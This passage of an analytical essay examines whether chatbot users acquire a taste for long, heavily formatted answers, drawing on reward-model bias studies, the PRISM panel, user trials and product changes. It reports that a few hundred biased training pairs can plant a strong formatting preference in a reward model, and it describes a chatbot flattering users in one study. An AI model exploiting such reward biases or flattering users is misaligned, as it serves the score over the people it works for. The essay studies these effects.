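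Zhang and colleagues' data include a likely example of a reward model turning small differences in its training data into strong preferences. The model was trained on 700,000 comparisons in which bold text appeared in 2.4% of the chosen answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones. In the matched pairs, it scored the answer with bold text higher 95.5% of the time. Emoji appeared in 0.49% of the chosen answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones, and the model scored the answer with emoji higher only 15% of the time.

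How the choices were counted can't explain the gap on length, because people chose the longer version less than half the time and the models chose it more than half the time. A model that predicted people's choices perfectly would usually choose the shorter version. The more likely cause is that longer answers in ordinary training data often contain more information, and models can detect length more easily than completeness. When someone adds words without adding information, a careful reader may notice the padding while the model still gives the answer a higher score.

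Two reward models that Wang and colleagues trained show how much this can depend on the data. Both started from the same Llama model and were trained on human judgements, one on English general, science and programming tasks and the other on tasks in other languages. The researchers tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with versions that contain a deliberate error. The figures show how often each model picked the correct answer when that answer was concise.

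| Incorrect answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |

Lengthening the incorrect answer lowered the English model's score by 24.8 percentage points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. The two groups of annotators worked for different contractors and judged different tasks, and the multilingual answers were shorter, so these figures don't establish that the English-language annotators cared four times as much about length.

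### A bias from a few hundred examples

A reward model can also acquire a bias that hardly any of its raters share. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They removed every answer that contained the pattern under test, either bold text or a list, which left about 71,600 comparisons. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The counts of added pairs in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages.

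| Biased pairs added | As a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding about 100 pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. For bold text, the large increase came between 250 and 500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues call the 57.5% preference for bold before they added any pairs a significant bias, but with 200 test pairs it is only just outside the range expected from chance.

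The experiment makes bias easier to learn than it would be in ordinary data, because the added pairs all favoured the pattern and the rest of the training set had no examples that could contradict them. In a normal dataset, some answers with lists lose. Even so, paid annotators can produce 500 comparisons with little work. When a few contractors supply much of the data, as in WebGPT, their shared liking for lists could influence a reward model far more than a poll of all the raters would suggest. Training a chatbot to score highly with that model can then exaggerate the bias.

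Correcting reward models without checking what people prefer can introduce the opposite error. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on pairs in which the longer or more structured version was the wrong choice. The models' preference for length fell by about 15 points, which brought it closer to people's. On structure, the models had already matched people, and retraining slightly increased their rate of disagreement with people, from 12.6% of pairs to 17.3%.

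### What matched pairs say about when a taste formed

Raters still prefer structured answers when the content is the same, but their judgements, like Arena's votes, can't show whether they had this preference before they began using chatbots.

The result for length is slightly more informative about an acquired taste. The raters had passed an assessment for AI tasks, so they had probably read more chatbot text than most people. If reading long answers taught people to like length for its own sake, these raters should have been among the most likely to choose the longer of two equally informative versions, but they usually chose the shorter. They might still have learned to expect more detail from a chatbot and to prefer long answers that provide it. The comparison couldn't detect that change because the longer versions were padded without adding information.

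## Whether people's ratings changed as they used chatbots more

The most useful evidence of an acquired taste would come from testing the same people before and after a long period of chatbot use. PRISM, a dataset of ratings from late 2023, and its 2025 follow-up come close to this. About a third of the original participants returned for the follow-up, and most of them had begun to use chatbots more often in the two years between.

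### The same people, two years apart

PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant described in a few sentences how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Participants then wrote their own opening messages, and up to four models answered each one. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from distorting the ratings.

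In September 2025 the *PRISM-X* team brought back 530 of these people. They typed a prompt, saw answers from four versions of Llama side by side, picked the one they preferred, and then talked to all four models. One was the ordinary model, and another received a written description of the participant along with the prompt. The researchers had preference-tuned the other two on the 2023 ratings; one learned only from everyone's pooled ratings, while the other also learned what set each participant apart.

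Between the two rounds, the share of participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Overall, 76% used chatbots more often than before, and only 4% used them less. This is a large rise in exposure to chatbot answers, but frequency of use is a crude measure of that exposure. Someone who asks for a one-line translation every day may read less formatted text than someone who asks for one long report a week.

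When participants reread their 2023 descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, but 46.8% edited them when given the chance. The researchers call the edits small, but the average edit changed 121 characters, or about 20 words, which is enough to add a request for short answers in plain paragraphs.

The researchers sorted the wishes in these statements by theme. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. If a large group had started asking for longer or more structured answers, this analysis should have shown it. But people may not mention length when they describe an ideal AI, even if length affects their choices.

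### What people said and what they rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the 2023 data to compare what people said they wanted with what they rated highly. They analysed 29,347 opening answers, rated by 1,396 participants, with a regression that can be written as

rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

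The conversation effect accounts for anything shared by all the answers to one prompt, such as a generous rater or an easy question. The model effect accounts for some models being better than others, and the position effect accounts for where an answer appeared on the screen. The weights then show which features were associated with higher ratings when the same person rated several answers to the same prompt.

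Length had the largest weight of the 12 features. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, while one with one standard deviation more lists, headings and bold lines scored 1.93 points higher. Staying closer to the subject of the prompt raised an answer's score by 3.69 points, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI lowered it by 2.14. These effects are modest, since the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

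Chen and colleagues found that participants' priorities among seven qualities, inferred from their importance ratings, did not predict how much weight they gave to length. People who put factuality first, for example, rewarded length about as much as people who put creativity first. The absolute ratings did predict the length weight, mainly because people who wanted an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. The researchers had not expected this, so it needs confirmation in other data.

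The survey did not ask about length, but some participants raised it in written feedback after a conversation. A keyword search found that 24% had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. These requests correlated with the ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in a fifth of their other conversations would have a length weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who never asked for them. The estimate is rough because the search missed roughly four-fifths of the requests that a human reader would have found.

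People with the same priorities can therefore differ in how much they favor longer answers, so the 92% agreement in 2025 doesn't show that ratings were stable.

In 2025, participants reread their own written descriptions, not their importance ratings. The descriptions were hardly more useful than the ratings for predicting choices. Chen and colleagues tested whether people preferred answers that resembled what they had written. Adding this resemblance to a regression that already predicted 65.8% of choices between two answers raised its accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, which could easily be chance. To learn whether tastes in length have changed, researchers should ask people directly in a survey how long they want answers to be.

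### The effect of length in each round

In 2025, each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied by 1.57 the odds that a participant would choose it. If four answers were otherwise equally attractive, participants would choose one that was 100 characters longer than the rest 34% of the time instead of 25%. With only two answers, they would choose the longer one 61% of the time instead of 50%.

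This effect looks much larger than the one on Scale AI's Showdown, where the raw win rates imply a length weight of about 0.08 per hundred words on the Bradley-Terry scale. The *PRISM-X* figure would be about 2.7 if every additional word counted equally. But the ordinary model's opening answers in *PRISM-X* averaged only 306 characters, or about 50 words. Another 100 characters, or about 17 words, made such an answer a third longer, which is enough room for a second reason or an example, but would hardly change a 500-word answer.

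The odds of 1.57 would be more informative with a matching figure from 2023, but the published results for the two rounds use different scales:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,396 | 530 of the original group |
| Models | 21, from many developers | Four versions of Llama |
| Opening answer | Median of 57 words | Averages of about 45 to 60 words, depending on the model |
| Judgement | Score for each answer | Choice of one answer from four |
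| Effect of length | 5.56 points per standard deviation | Odds multiplied by 1.57 per 100 characters |

Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how much the 2023 answers varied in length and how differences in scores translated into choices. The 2023 regression also adjusts for 11 other features. In addition, a length limit cut off 12.9% of the 2023 answers mid-sentence. Raters tended to give these answers lower scores, so an analysis that ignored this could underestimate how much people liked length that year.

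The answers in both rounds were far shorter than most of what people read on ChatGPT, so these data can't show whether someone used to 400-word answers would choose 400 words over 200, or a page with many headings over a page of prose. That person might still choose the longest of four answers of around 50 words, perhaps more eagerly than in 2023.

### Why the tuned models' success is ambiguous

The two models tuned on the 2023 ratings wrote opening answers of 355 characters on average, 71 more than the two models without this tuning and 49 more than the ordinary model alone. The tuning therefore lengthened answers even though the rated answers were supposed to stay under 50 words. Over a whole conversation, the gap grew to 297 characters.

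Participants chose the personally tuned model 31.8% of the time and the one tuned on pooled ratings 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary model and 17.7% for the one with a written description. Adjusting for length sharply reduced the advantage of the model tuned on pooled ratings, but the personally tuned model kept a significant lead over the ordinary one.

In 2025, people thus still preferred the models built from their own 2023 ratings. They would have chosen the longer answers whether their liking for length had stayed the same or doubled. The result is evidence only against the possibility that people had grown tired enough of longer answers to turn against them, and only for answers of around 50 words.

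If individual tastes had drifted, the personally tuned model should have lost some of its advantage over the model tuned on pooled ratings. Its lead was small, at 1.46 points out of 100, but that may instead be because each participant's 2023 ratings contained too little information about that person. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations, typically six, into two random halves and estimated the length weight separately in each. Across participants, the two estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02.

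People seemed to differ in their taste for length. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight each person gave to length varied with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23, measured in standard deviations of that person's ratings. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people preferred the shorter answer when other features were equal. Six conversations are not enough to identify those people, so nobody can use these data to trace how one person's taste changed from 2023 to 2025.

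Researchers could still compare the group's average in the two years. The easiest way would be to fit the same regression to the 530 returning participants' choices in each round. It would be better to have these people rate the answers they saw in 2023 again, because the people, content and task would then be the same and only the two years between ratings would differ.

A rough calculation suggests that re-rating could detect a large change in the length weight. The 2023 estimate has a standard error of 0.31 points with 1,396 participants, which would be about 0.50 with 530. The difference between two such estimates would have a standard error of about 0.71, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2 points, roughly a third of the original weight. The comparison would almost certainly detect a doubling of the weight but could easily miss a 10% rise.

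Much else changed over those two years. Participants grew older, and better models may have made the 2023 answers look poor. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing the participants who increased their use with the roughly one-fifth whose use had not changed, which would cancel out changes that affected everyone equally. The two groups might still differ in other ways, because people decided for themselves whether to use chatbots more.

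### Heavy and light users

Chen and colleagues tested whether experienced users' ratings in the 2023 data matched their stated priorities more closely than other people's did. The match was about the same for people who used language models at least weekly and those who used them less, and for people who were very familiar with the technology and those who were not. That leaves open whether experience changed how much people valued length, since experienced users could have given it twice as much weight as newcomers without affecting the result.

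The paper does not test whether the weight on length varied with experience. The closest analysis let the weights on all the features vary with participants' demographics and their experience with AI. This lowered accuracy in predicting new choices by 0.55 percentage points. But a regression with that many extra terms can easily fit noise, so the result doesn't rule out a link between experience and one particular weight.

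Testing the link would require adding one term to the regression, length multiplied by frequency of use. Chen and colleagues estimated similar terms for some of the importance ratings, with standard errors of about 0.23 points. With that precision, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the length weight of about 0.6 points per standard deviation of use, which is a little over a tenth of the average weight. A null result would make a large acquired taste among the heavy users of 2023 unlikely.

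A positive result would be harder to interpret. People who like long answers may use chatbots more, and heavy users also write different prompts. In *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025), 450 people used ChatGPT to work through a decision, such as how to rank three diets. Frequent users hedged less in their prompts and changed their prompting strategy more often. In PRISM, the length weight was 1.38 points higher for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. If heavy users write longer prompts or raise more controversial subjects, they will seem to care more about answer length even if their tastes are no different.

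*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared frequent and infrequent chatbot users, but it studied flattery rather than length or formatting. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After participants said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to be more flattering.

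Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using the ordinary chatbot, even though it gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, so they seemed less likely than others to have their leanings reinforced by an agreeable chatbot.

Perhaps experience had taught them to look past the flattery and use the information. Or people who are good at weighing advice may be more likely to use AI every week. Participants chose how often they used AI, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. It also covers people's decisions, not which style they preferred. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked about the chatbots themselves, participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People can evidently tire of flattery when there is enough of it,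 and the same may be true of length.

### A month of assigned conversations

The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI shows that randomly assigned use can change a preference, although this preference was about whom to confide in rather than how answers are written. The researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They gave one group personal topics and another non-personal topics, and let the third talk about anything. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could say yes to both.

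| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All three groups were supposed to use the same chatbot for the same minimum time each day, but the preference for AI rose only among people who discussed personal matters or could choose their subject. Total time with a chatbot was therefore a poor measure of the relevant exposure. The same may be true of formatting, since someone who asks for one briefing a week may see far more headings than someone who chats casually for an hour a day.

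Before the month began, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce between groups of around 330 people. Uneven dropout may have contributed to it, since the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Dropout could still have affected this estimate if the people who left one group differed from those who left another in ways the survey didn't measure.

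The trial had no group that went without AI, and it relied on what people said they would do. Some of the change may also come from people learning what chatbots can do. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot has more to learn from trying it than a daily user does from seeing another bulleted list.

A month of exposure can also reduce a preference, as it did for warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The preference for formatted answers could follow either pattern, so researchers would have to vary the formatting itself to find out.

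### A trial of formatted answers

Researchers could randomly assign people to spend several weeks using a chatbot that answers either in plain paragraphs or with headings, bullets and bold text. Both versions should use the same model and give answers of the same length. Ideally, the model would write each answer once, and a program would then display it in one of the two layouts. Otherwise the formatted answers might differ in quality from the plain ones, and participants could learn to associate formatting with quality. A separate trial could randomly assign people to short or long answers.

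Everyone would judge the same pairs of answers, each pair made up of a plain and a formatted version of the same text. If participants wrote their own prompts for this part, the groups might compare different kinds of answers. They would judge some pairs before the trial, some at the end, and some a week or two later. The early judgements would help show whether a gap between the groups arose because people who read formatted answers came to like them more or because people who read prose lost interest in formatting. The last judgements would show whether the change lasted.

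Some additional pairs should include an answer with a known error, to check whether participants have simply become more consistent. Researchers should also measure how long participants take to find a fact in each layout, to distinguish liking the formatting from the kind of acquired skill that Stigler and Becker describe.

### How many people it would need

Suppose the group that reads prose picks the formatted version 56% of the time, and the group that reads formatted answers picks it 59% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the preference has grown by about half, from 0.24 to 0.36. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is roughly

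n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages as decimals, 0.56 and 0.59. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The first term is 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.488, and the squared difference is 0.0009, which gives about 4,250 judgements per group.

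The number of judgements needed depends heavily on how much tastes change. If the preference doubled, the formatted version would win about 62% of the time, and about 1,100 judgements per group would be enough. If it grew by only a tenth, each group would need about 110,000. A small trial that found no difference would therefore rule out a rapid change in taste but not a slow one.

Each participant can judge many pairs, but those judgements aren't independent, because someone who likes bullets will tend to choose them every time. If each person judges m pairs and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of r, the required number rises by a factor of

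1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group would need about 8,300 judgements from about 410 people. The table gives the approximate number of people per group for other combinations.

| Pairs judged by each person | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 460 | 620 | 810 |
| 20 | 250 | 410 | 620 |
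| 50 | 130 | 290 | 500 |

Showing each person more pairs helps less when that person's choices are highly correlated, because further answers from someone who always picks bullets add little information. If Chen and colleagues' estimates of how much people differ applied to these choices, the correlation would be only about 0.01. It could be higher when the two versions have the same content, since participants would then have little except layout to judge by.

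The choice of answer pairs also affects how many judgements a study needs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters preferred the structured version about 90% of the time when the content matched. From there, the same shift on the Bradley-Terry scale would raise the figure by only 1 percentage point, and each group would need about 12,000 independent judgements to detect it. Researchers could avoid this by removing a useful detail from the formatted versions, which would make the choice difficult enough for a small change in taste to alter it.

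Participants would also read other chatbots' answers during the trial. If this halved the difference between the groups, from 3 percentage points to 1.5, the required number of judgements would quadruple to about 17,000 per group. Recruiting people who rarely use chatbots would reduce this exposure, but their tastes might change faster than those of people who already read formatted answers every day.

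If people dropped out at the same rate as in Shi and colleagues' trial, researchers would have to enrol about 2,100 people to finish with 410 in each group, which is still fewer than that trial enrolled. A company with its own chatbot could run a much larger version by changing the default layout for a random sample of its users. It would need to measure their preferences with the same pairs of answers, not by how long they stayed in the conversation.

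## User complaints, style settings and product changes, 2025 to 2026

Companies often change the style of a chatbot that people already use. They usually change it for everyone within days instead of randomly assigning users to different styles, so the effect is hard to isolate. The little they publish about users' responses gives some idea of which styles people missed after they were removed and which remaining ones annoyed them.

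### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which many people had used since 2024. Users protested, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-4o was back for all paying users by 12 August. Users had found GPT-5 "too reserved and professional", so on 15 August OpenAI made it warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question".

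This kind of protest would follow if people had acquired a taste for GPT-4o's style after reading its answers for a year. They would then find GPT-5 worse even if a newcomer didn't. But people who had liked GPT-4o from the first day would have protested too, as would people who had built their work around it.

OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. These reasons don't include length, headings or lists, so the episode is weak evidence about whether users acquire a taste for any of them.

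Some users were attached to GPT-4o almost as they would be to a person. One user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots lost some of their appeal within a month. The protests over GPT-4o are weak evidence against that finding, because users who had tired of its warmth had no reason to ask for it back, and the protesters were therefore mostly people who still liked it.

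OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage probably understates demand, because only paying users could select GPT-4o. Hypothetically, if 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it.

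Even so, most people had switched to newer models within six months. They may have grown used to them, which would be an acquired taste. But OpenAI had also used their feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the newer models may have become more like GPT-4o. OpenAI could at least have learned whether former users preferred GPT-4o's answers or only its name by showing them pairs of answers without the models' names.

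### Settings for headers, lists and emoji

On 19 December 2025, OpenAI also added separate settings to ChatGPT for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can turn each one up or down, or leave it at the default.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the setting for headers and lists with tips for a job interview. ChatGPT gives a titled checklist of five items when the setting is turned up and three sentences of prose when it is turned down. The checklist is shorter, at about 30 words compared with 39. Unlike the checklist, the prose explains why an applicant should research the company, but it omits the checklist's advice on what to wear. Users may therefore turn lists up because they want a quicker answer, or down because they want more explanation.

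None of the four settings controls length directly. Users who want shorter answers can write their own instructions or choose the "Efficient" base style, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes as shorter and more direct.

OpenAI's descriptions of the settings include no figures on how many people use them or which way they adjust them. It has published such a figure for another choice, saying in September 2026 that more than 70% of people who used ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected data without asking each time.

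A similar figure for lists would show that people's preferences differ, but not why. Someone who chooses fewer lists may have disliked bullet points before ever using ChatGPT, or may have tired of them after a year of using it.

The timing of these choices would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in their first month 1% of users turn lists down and 1% turn them up, and that after a year the figures are 4% and 2%. Both have risen, perhaps because more people have found the menu, but users who want fewer lists now outnumber those who want more by two to one, as wear-out predicts. An acquired taste would shift the ratio the other way. OpenAI would also have to account for people who had stopped using ChatGPT, since those most annoyed by lists might have left during the year.

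### Changes to the default style

Most users probably never open these settings, so changes to the default affect far more people. The ChatGPT release notes and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes in both directions.

| Date | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o uses more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o uses fewer emoji and fewer levels of markdown, and is slightly more concise |
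| 13 June 2025 | Search answers become more comprehensive, and may be longer |
| 30 January 2026 | Answers include more visuals and highlight important names, which makes them easier to scan |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default model, gives tighter answers with less formatting and fewer emoji |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant uses less templated formatting |
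| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 can add diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and interactive tools to its answers |

OpenAI increased GPT-4o's use of emoji in January 2025, asked users what they thought, and reduced it eight weeks later. Users may have tired of the emoji in that time, or disliked them from the start. OpenAI published no count of the replies. Emoji had almost no effect on Arena's votes that spring, so OpenAI had little reason to make either change based on those votes.

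The updates of May and June 2026 are the best evidence for wear-out from any of these products. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says that the new model reduces "verbosity and overformatting that can make responses too long". OpenAI promised fewer long or bullet-heavy answers in another update 23 days later, so the first had evidently not solved the problem.

It is unclear how much shorter the answers became. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model* reports that the model uses roughly 30% fewer words. That figure probably describes one example, because the longer quotation in Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model* continues with praise for the tone of a particular response.

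In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a new tea shop to try. The older model's answer has about 230 words and names seven shops, while the new model's has about 205 words and names four. Both use bullets, and the new answer also introduces each shop with a short line above it. OpenAI chose this example to show how the model uses what it knows about the user, so other answers may have changed more.

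The updates would be evidence of wear-out only if the same people liked long, bulleted answers less than they once did. But the answers also changed. If ChatGPT's answers grew longer and more heavily bulleted, as those on Arena did in Caoui's data, someone who always wanted about five bullets would have been content in 2024 and annoyed a year later without any change in taste.

OpenAI also has its own reason to shorten answers, because each additional word uses computing time. It says the March 2026 update to ChatGPT's tone and flow directly reflected user feedback, but it doesn't say how many people had complained about length or bullets before the May updates.

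Users don't seem to have turned against structure in general. In November and December 2025, OpenAI reported that early testers had praised the clearer structure of answers from GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Its October 2026 update gives answers more visual structure, although ChatGPT can still reply in plain text. If OpenAI had believed users were tired of any layout, it would more likely have gone back to paragraphs. It may instead have concluded that people disliked getting the same headings and bullets whatever they asked.

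### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic limits formatting through Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it places before each conversation. A September 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System prompts* tells Claude to use only as much formatting as an answer needs to be clear. It also tells Claude to avoid bullets and numbered lists in prose and to write lists within sentences, in the form "some things include: x, y, and z".

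*What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (Breunig, 2026) reproduces a similar rule for Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026. The rule allows lists when the user asks for them or when the content has enough parts to justify them. This wording comes from a public collection of leaked prompts, so it is less certain than the text Anthropic published itself. In *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, Synowiec found that Anthropic dropped many other instructions over successive versions, including detailed ones on markdown, but kept the rule on lists and bullets.

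Willison, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), suggests that readers can often treat a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it to stop. If so, Claude tends to use more lists than Anthropic wants, and this continued in newer models. Preference tuning could cause this, since raters in matched comparisons nearly always choose the more structured answer.

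The rule is weaker evidence about users, because Anthropic doesn't say whether complaints, tests or its own editorial judgement led to it. The instruction to use minimum formatting is almost the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions, though Anthropic might have made it stricter if users had been tiring of lists. The unpublished parts of the prompt may also contain formatting instructions, since Willison reported in September 2026 that Anthropic still didn't publish all of it.

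### How people can vote for length and complain about it

OpenAI's June 2025 search update shows that a preference for new answers can coexist with complaints about their length. OpenAI said users in its tests preferred the new search to the old one, but in the same announcement it listed longer responses among the "known limitations".

Comparing two answers once is a different task from reading answers all day. At 240 words a minute, an extra 200 words take 50 seconds to read. A voter reads them once, or skims them, but someone who reads 20 such answers a day spends almost 17 minutes on the extra text.

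The Bradley-Terry formula can include this cost. Suppose two answers are alike except that one has 200 more words, with some useful detail among them:

P(choose the longer answer) = sigmoid(value of the extra detail − cost of reading it)

As an invented example, suppose the extra detail adds 0.6 to a longer answer's value to a voter and the effort of skimming subtracts 0.2. The voter picks the longer answer with probability sigmoid(0.4), or 60%. If the same person has to read every word during a busy day, the effort might subtract 0.9, which lowers the probability to sigmoid(−0.3), or 43%. So someone whose tastes haven't changed can vote for long answers and still want ChatGPT to write shorter ones.

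In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long its reasoning model thinks before answering, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. This is some evidence that time matters to people in ordinary use, though it concerns time spent waiting rather than reading.

People may also vote for a long answer because it contains an additional fact, yet complain about the paragraph that restates the question. OpenAI promised that GPT-5.5 Instant would shorten answers "without losing substance", which should please these voters. Similarly, Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually chose the shorter of two versions with nearly the same content. A dislike of padding explains both the complaints and the raters' choices without assuming that a taste for long answers wears out.

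The people who complain may not be the people who vote, either. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to OpenAI. If only 1% of them strongly disliked long answers, and 1% of those posted about it, there would be 70,000 complaints. Users happy with the length would have little reason to post. There could therefore be many complaints whether most users like long answers or dislike them without saying so.

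Users' complaints also depend on how long the answers already are. PRISM's participants asked for longer answers more often than shorter ones, but the answers they read were only around 50 words long. If those answers had been several hundred words long, many participants might have asked for shorter ones.

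## How a learned taste would compound through retraining

If people acquire a taste for the kind of answers they read, they will rate those answers higher, and a company that trains its next chatbot on the new ratings will make it produce more answers of that kind. Users then get used to that chatbot, and the cycle repeats. No study has followed the whole cycle for length or formatting, but a simple calculation shows what effect it could have and which quantities matter most.

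### An illustration with invented numbers

Let T be the answer length that users prefer, T₀ the length they preferred before they used chatbots, and S the length the current chatbot writes, all in words. In each round, users read the chatbot's answers for a while, and T changes by

a × (S − T) − m × (T − T₀)

The first part is learning from exposure. If a is 0.5, it moves users' preferred length halfway to the length they have been reading. The second part pulls them back towards their original preference, perhaps because they still read plenty of text that no chatbot wrote. The company then collects ratings and trains a new chatbot, which writes

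S = T + b

where b is the overshoot, the number of words by which the chatbot exceeds what its users prefer. Unlike the length weight in earlier sections, which rewards every extra word, T is an ideal length, and users dislike answers on either side of it.

Suppose users prefer 300-word answers and the overshoot is 30 words, so the first chatbot writes 330. With a = 0.5 and no pull back, users close half of the gap and come to prefer 315 words. The next chatbot writes 345, and users' preferred length T rises by another 15 words. After ten rounds users prefer 450 words and the next chatbot writes 480, although each chatbot's answers were only 30 words longer than its users wanted.

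| Case | a | m | b | T after ten rounds | S after ten rounds | Eventual T and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, no pull back | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 450 | 480 | Keep rising |
| Learning with pull back | 0.5 | 0.25 | 30 | 357 | 387 | 360 and 390 |
| Slow learning | 0.05 | 0 | 30 | 315 | 345 | Keep rising |
| No learning | 0 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 330 | 300 and 330 |
| No overshoot | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 and 300 |
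| Wear-out | −0.2 | 0 | 30 | 240 | 270 | Keep falling |
| Wear-out with pull back | −0.2 | 0.25 | 30 | 277 | 307 | 276 and 306 |

With m = 0.25, the pull back toward users' original preferred length strengthens as their preference moves away from it. When they prefer answers 60 words longer than they originally did, the pull is 0.25 × 60 = 15 words a round, which cancels the 15 words that learning adds. In general, T levels off at a × b / m words above T₀.

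Compounding needs both learning and overshoot. Without learning, every chatbot's answers stay 30 words too long. Users also have nothing new to get used to if the chatbot has no overshoot and matches their taste. A first chatbot that wrote 330 words by accident wouldn't start the loop if its successors had no overshoot, because T would rise once, to 315, and stay there.

A negative value of a represents wear-out, meaning that overlong answers make users want shorter ones. The chatbot then gets shorter every round but remains 30 words too long, so users keep complaining even as the company cuts. OpenAI's repeated promises of shorter answers in May 2026 would fit this pattern, but they would also fit a fixed taste and a company that had not yet removed all of its overshoot.

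Newcomers slow the loop in the same way as the pull back does. If people who prefer 300 words replace a tenth of the users each round, the average preference in the first case levels off at 435 words. This effect may be weakening, since few *PRISM-X* participants were still new to chatbots by 2025.

The result also depends on whether the overshoot stays the same size. If it is always 10% of the preferred length, then without pull back T grows by 5% a round and reaches 489 words after ten rounds. A pull back of 0.25 would still stop the growth, at 375 words, but one below 0.05 would not.

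Even the fastest of these cases is slow compared with the growth on Arena, where answers doubled in length in about a year, according to Caoui's data. At 15 words a round, a chatbot would need 22 rounds to go from 330 words to 660. Unless people learn much faster than this or overshoot is much larger, other causes account for most of the growth on Arena.

### Why training overshoots

Raters' mild preferences can become strong ones in a reward model, even when the biased examples make up less than 1% of its training data. Individual raters' random errors tend to cancel out, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that distortions many raters share can survive training and grow stronger through optimisation.

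Preference tuning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length along a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ words, and each extra word adds r to the score. The formula then increases the average length by

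r × σ² / β

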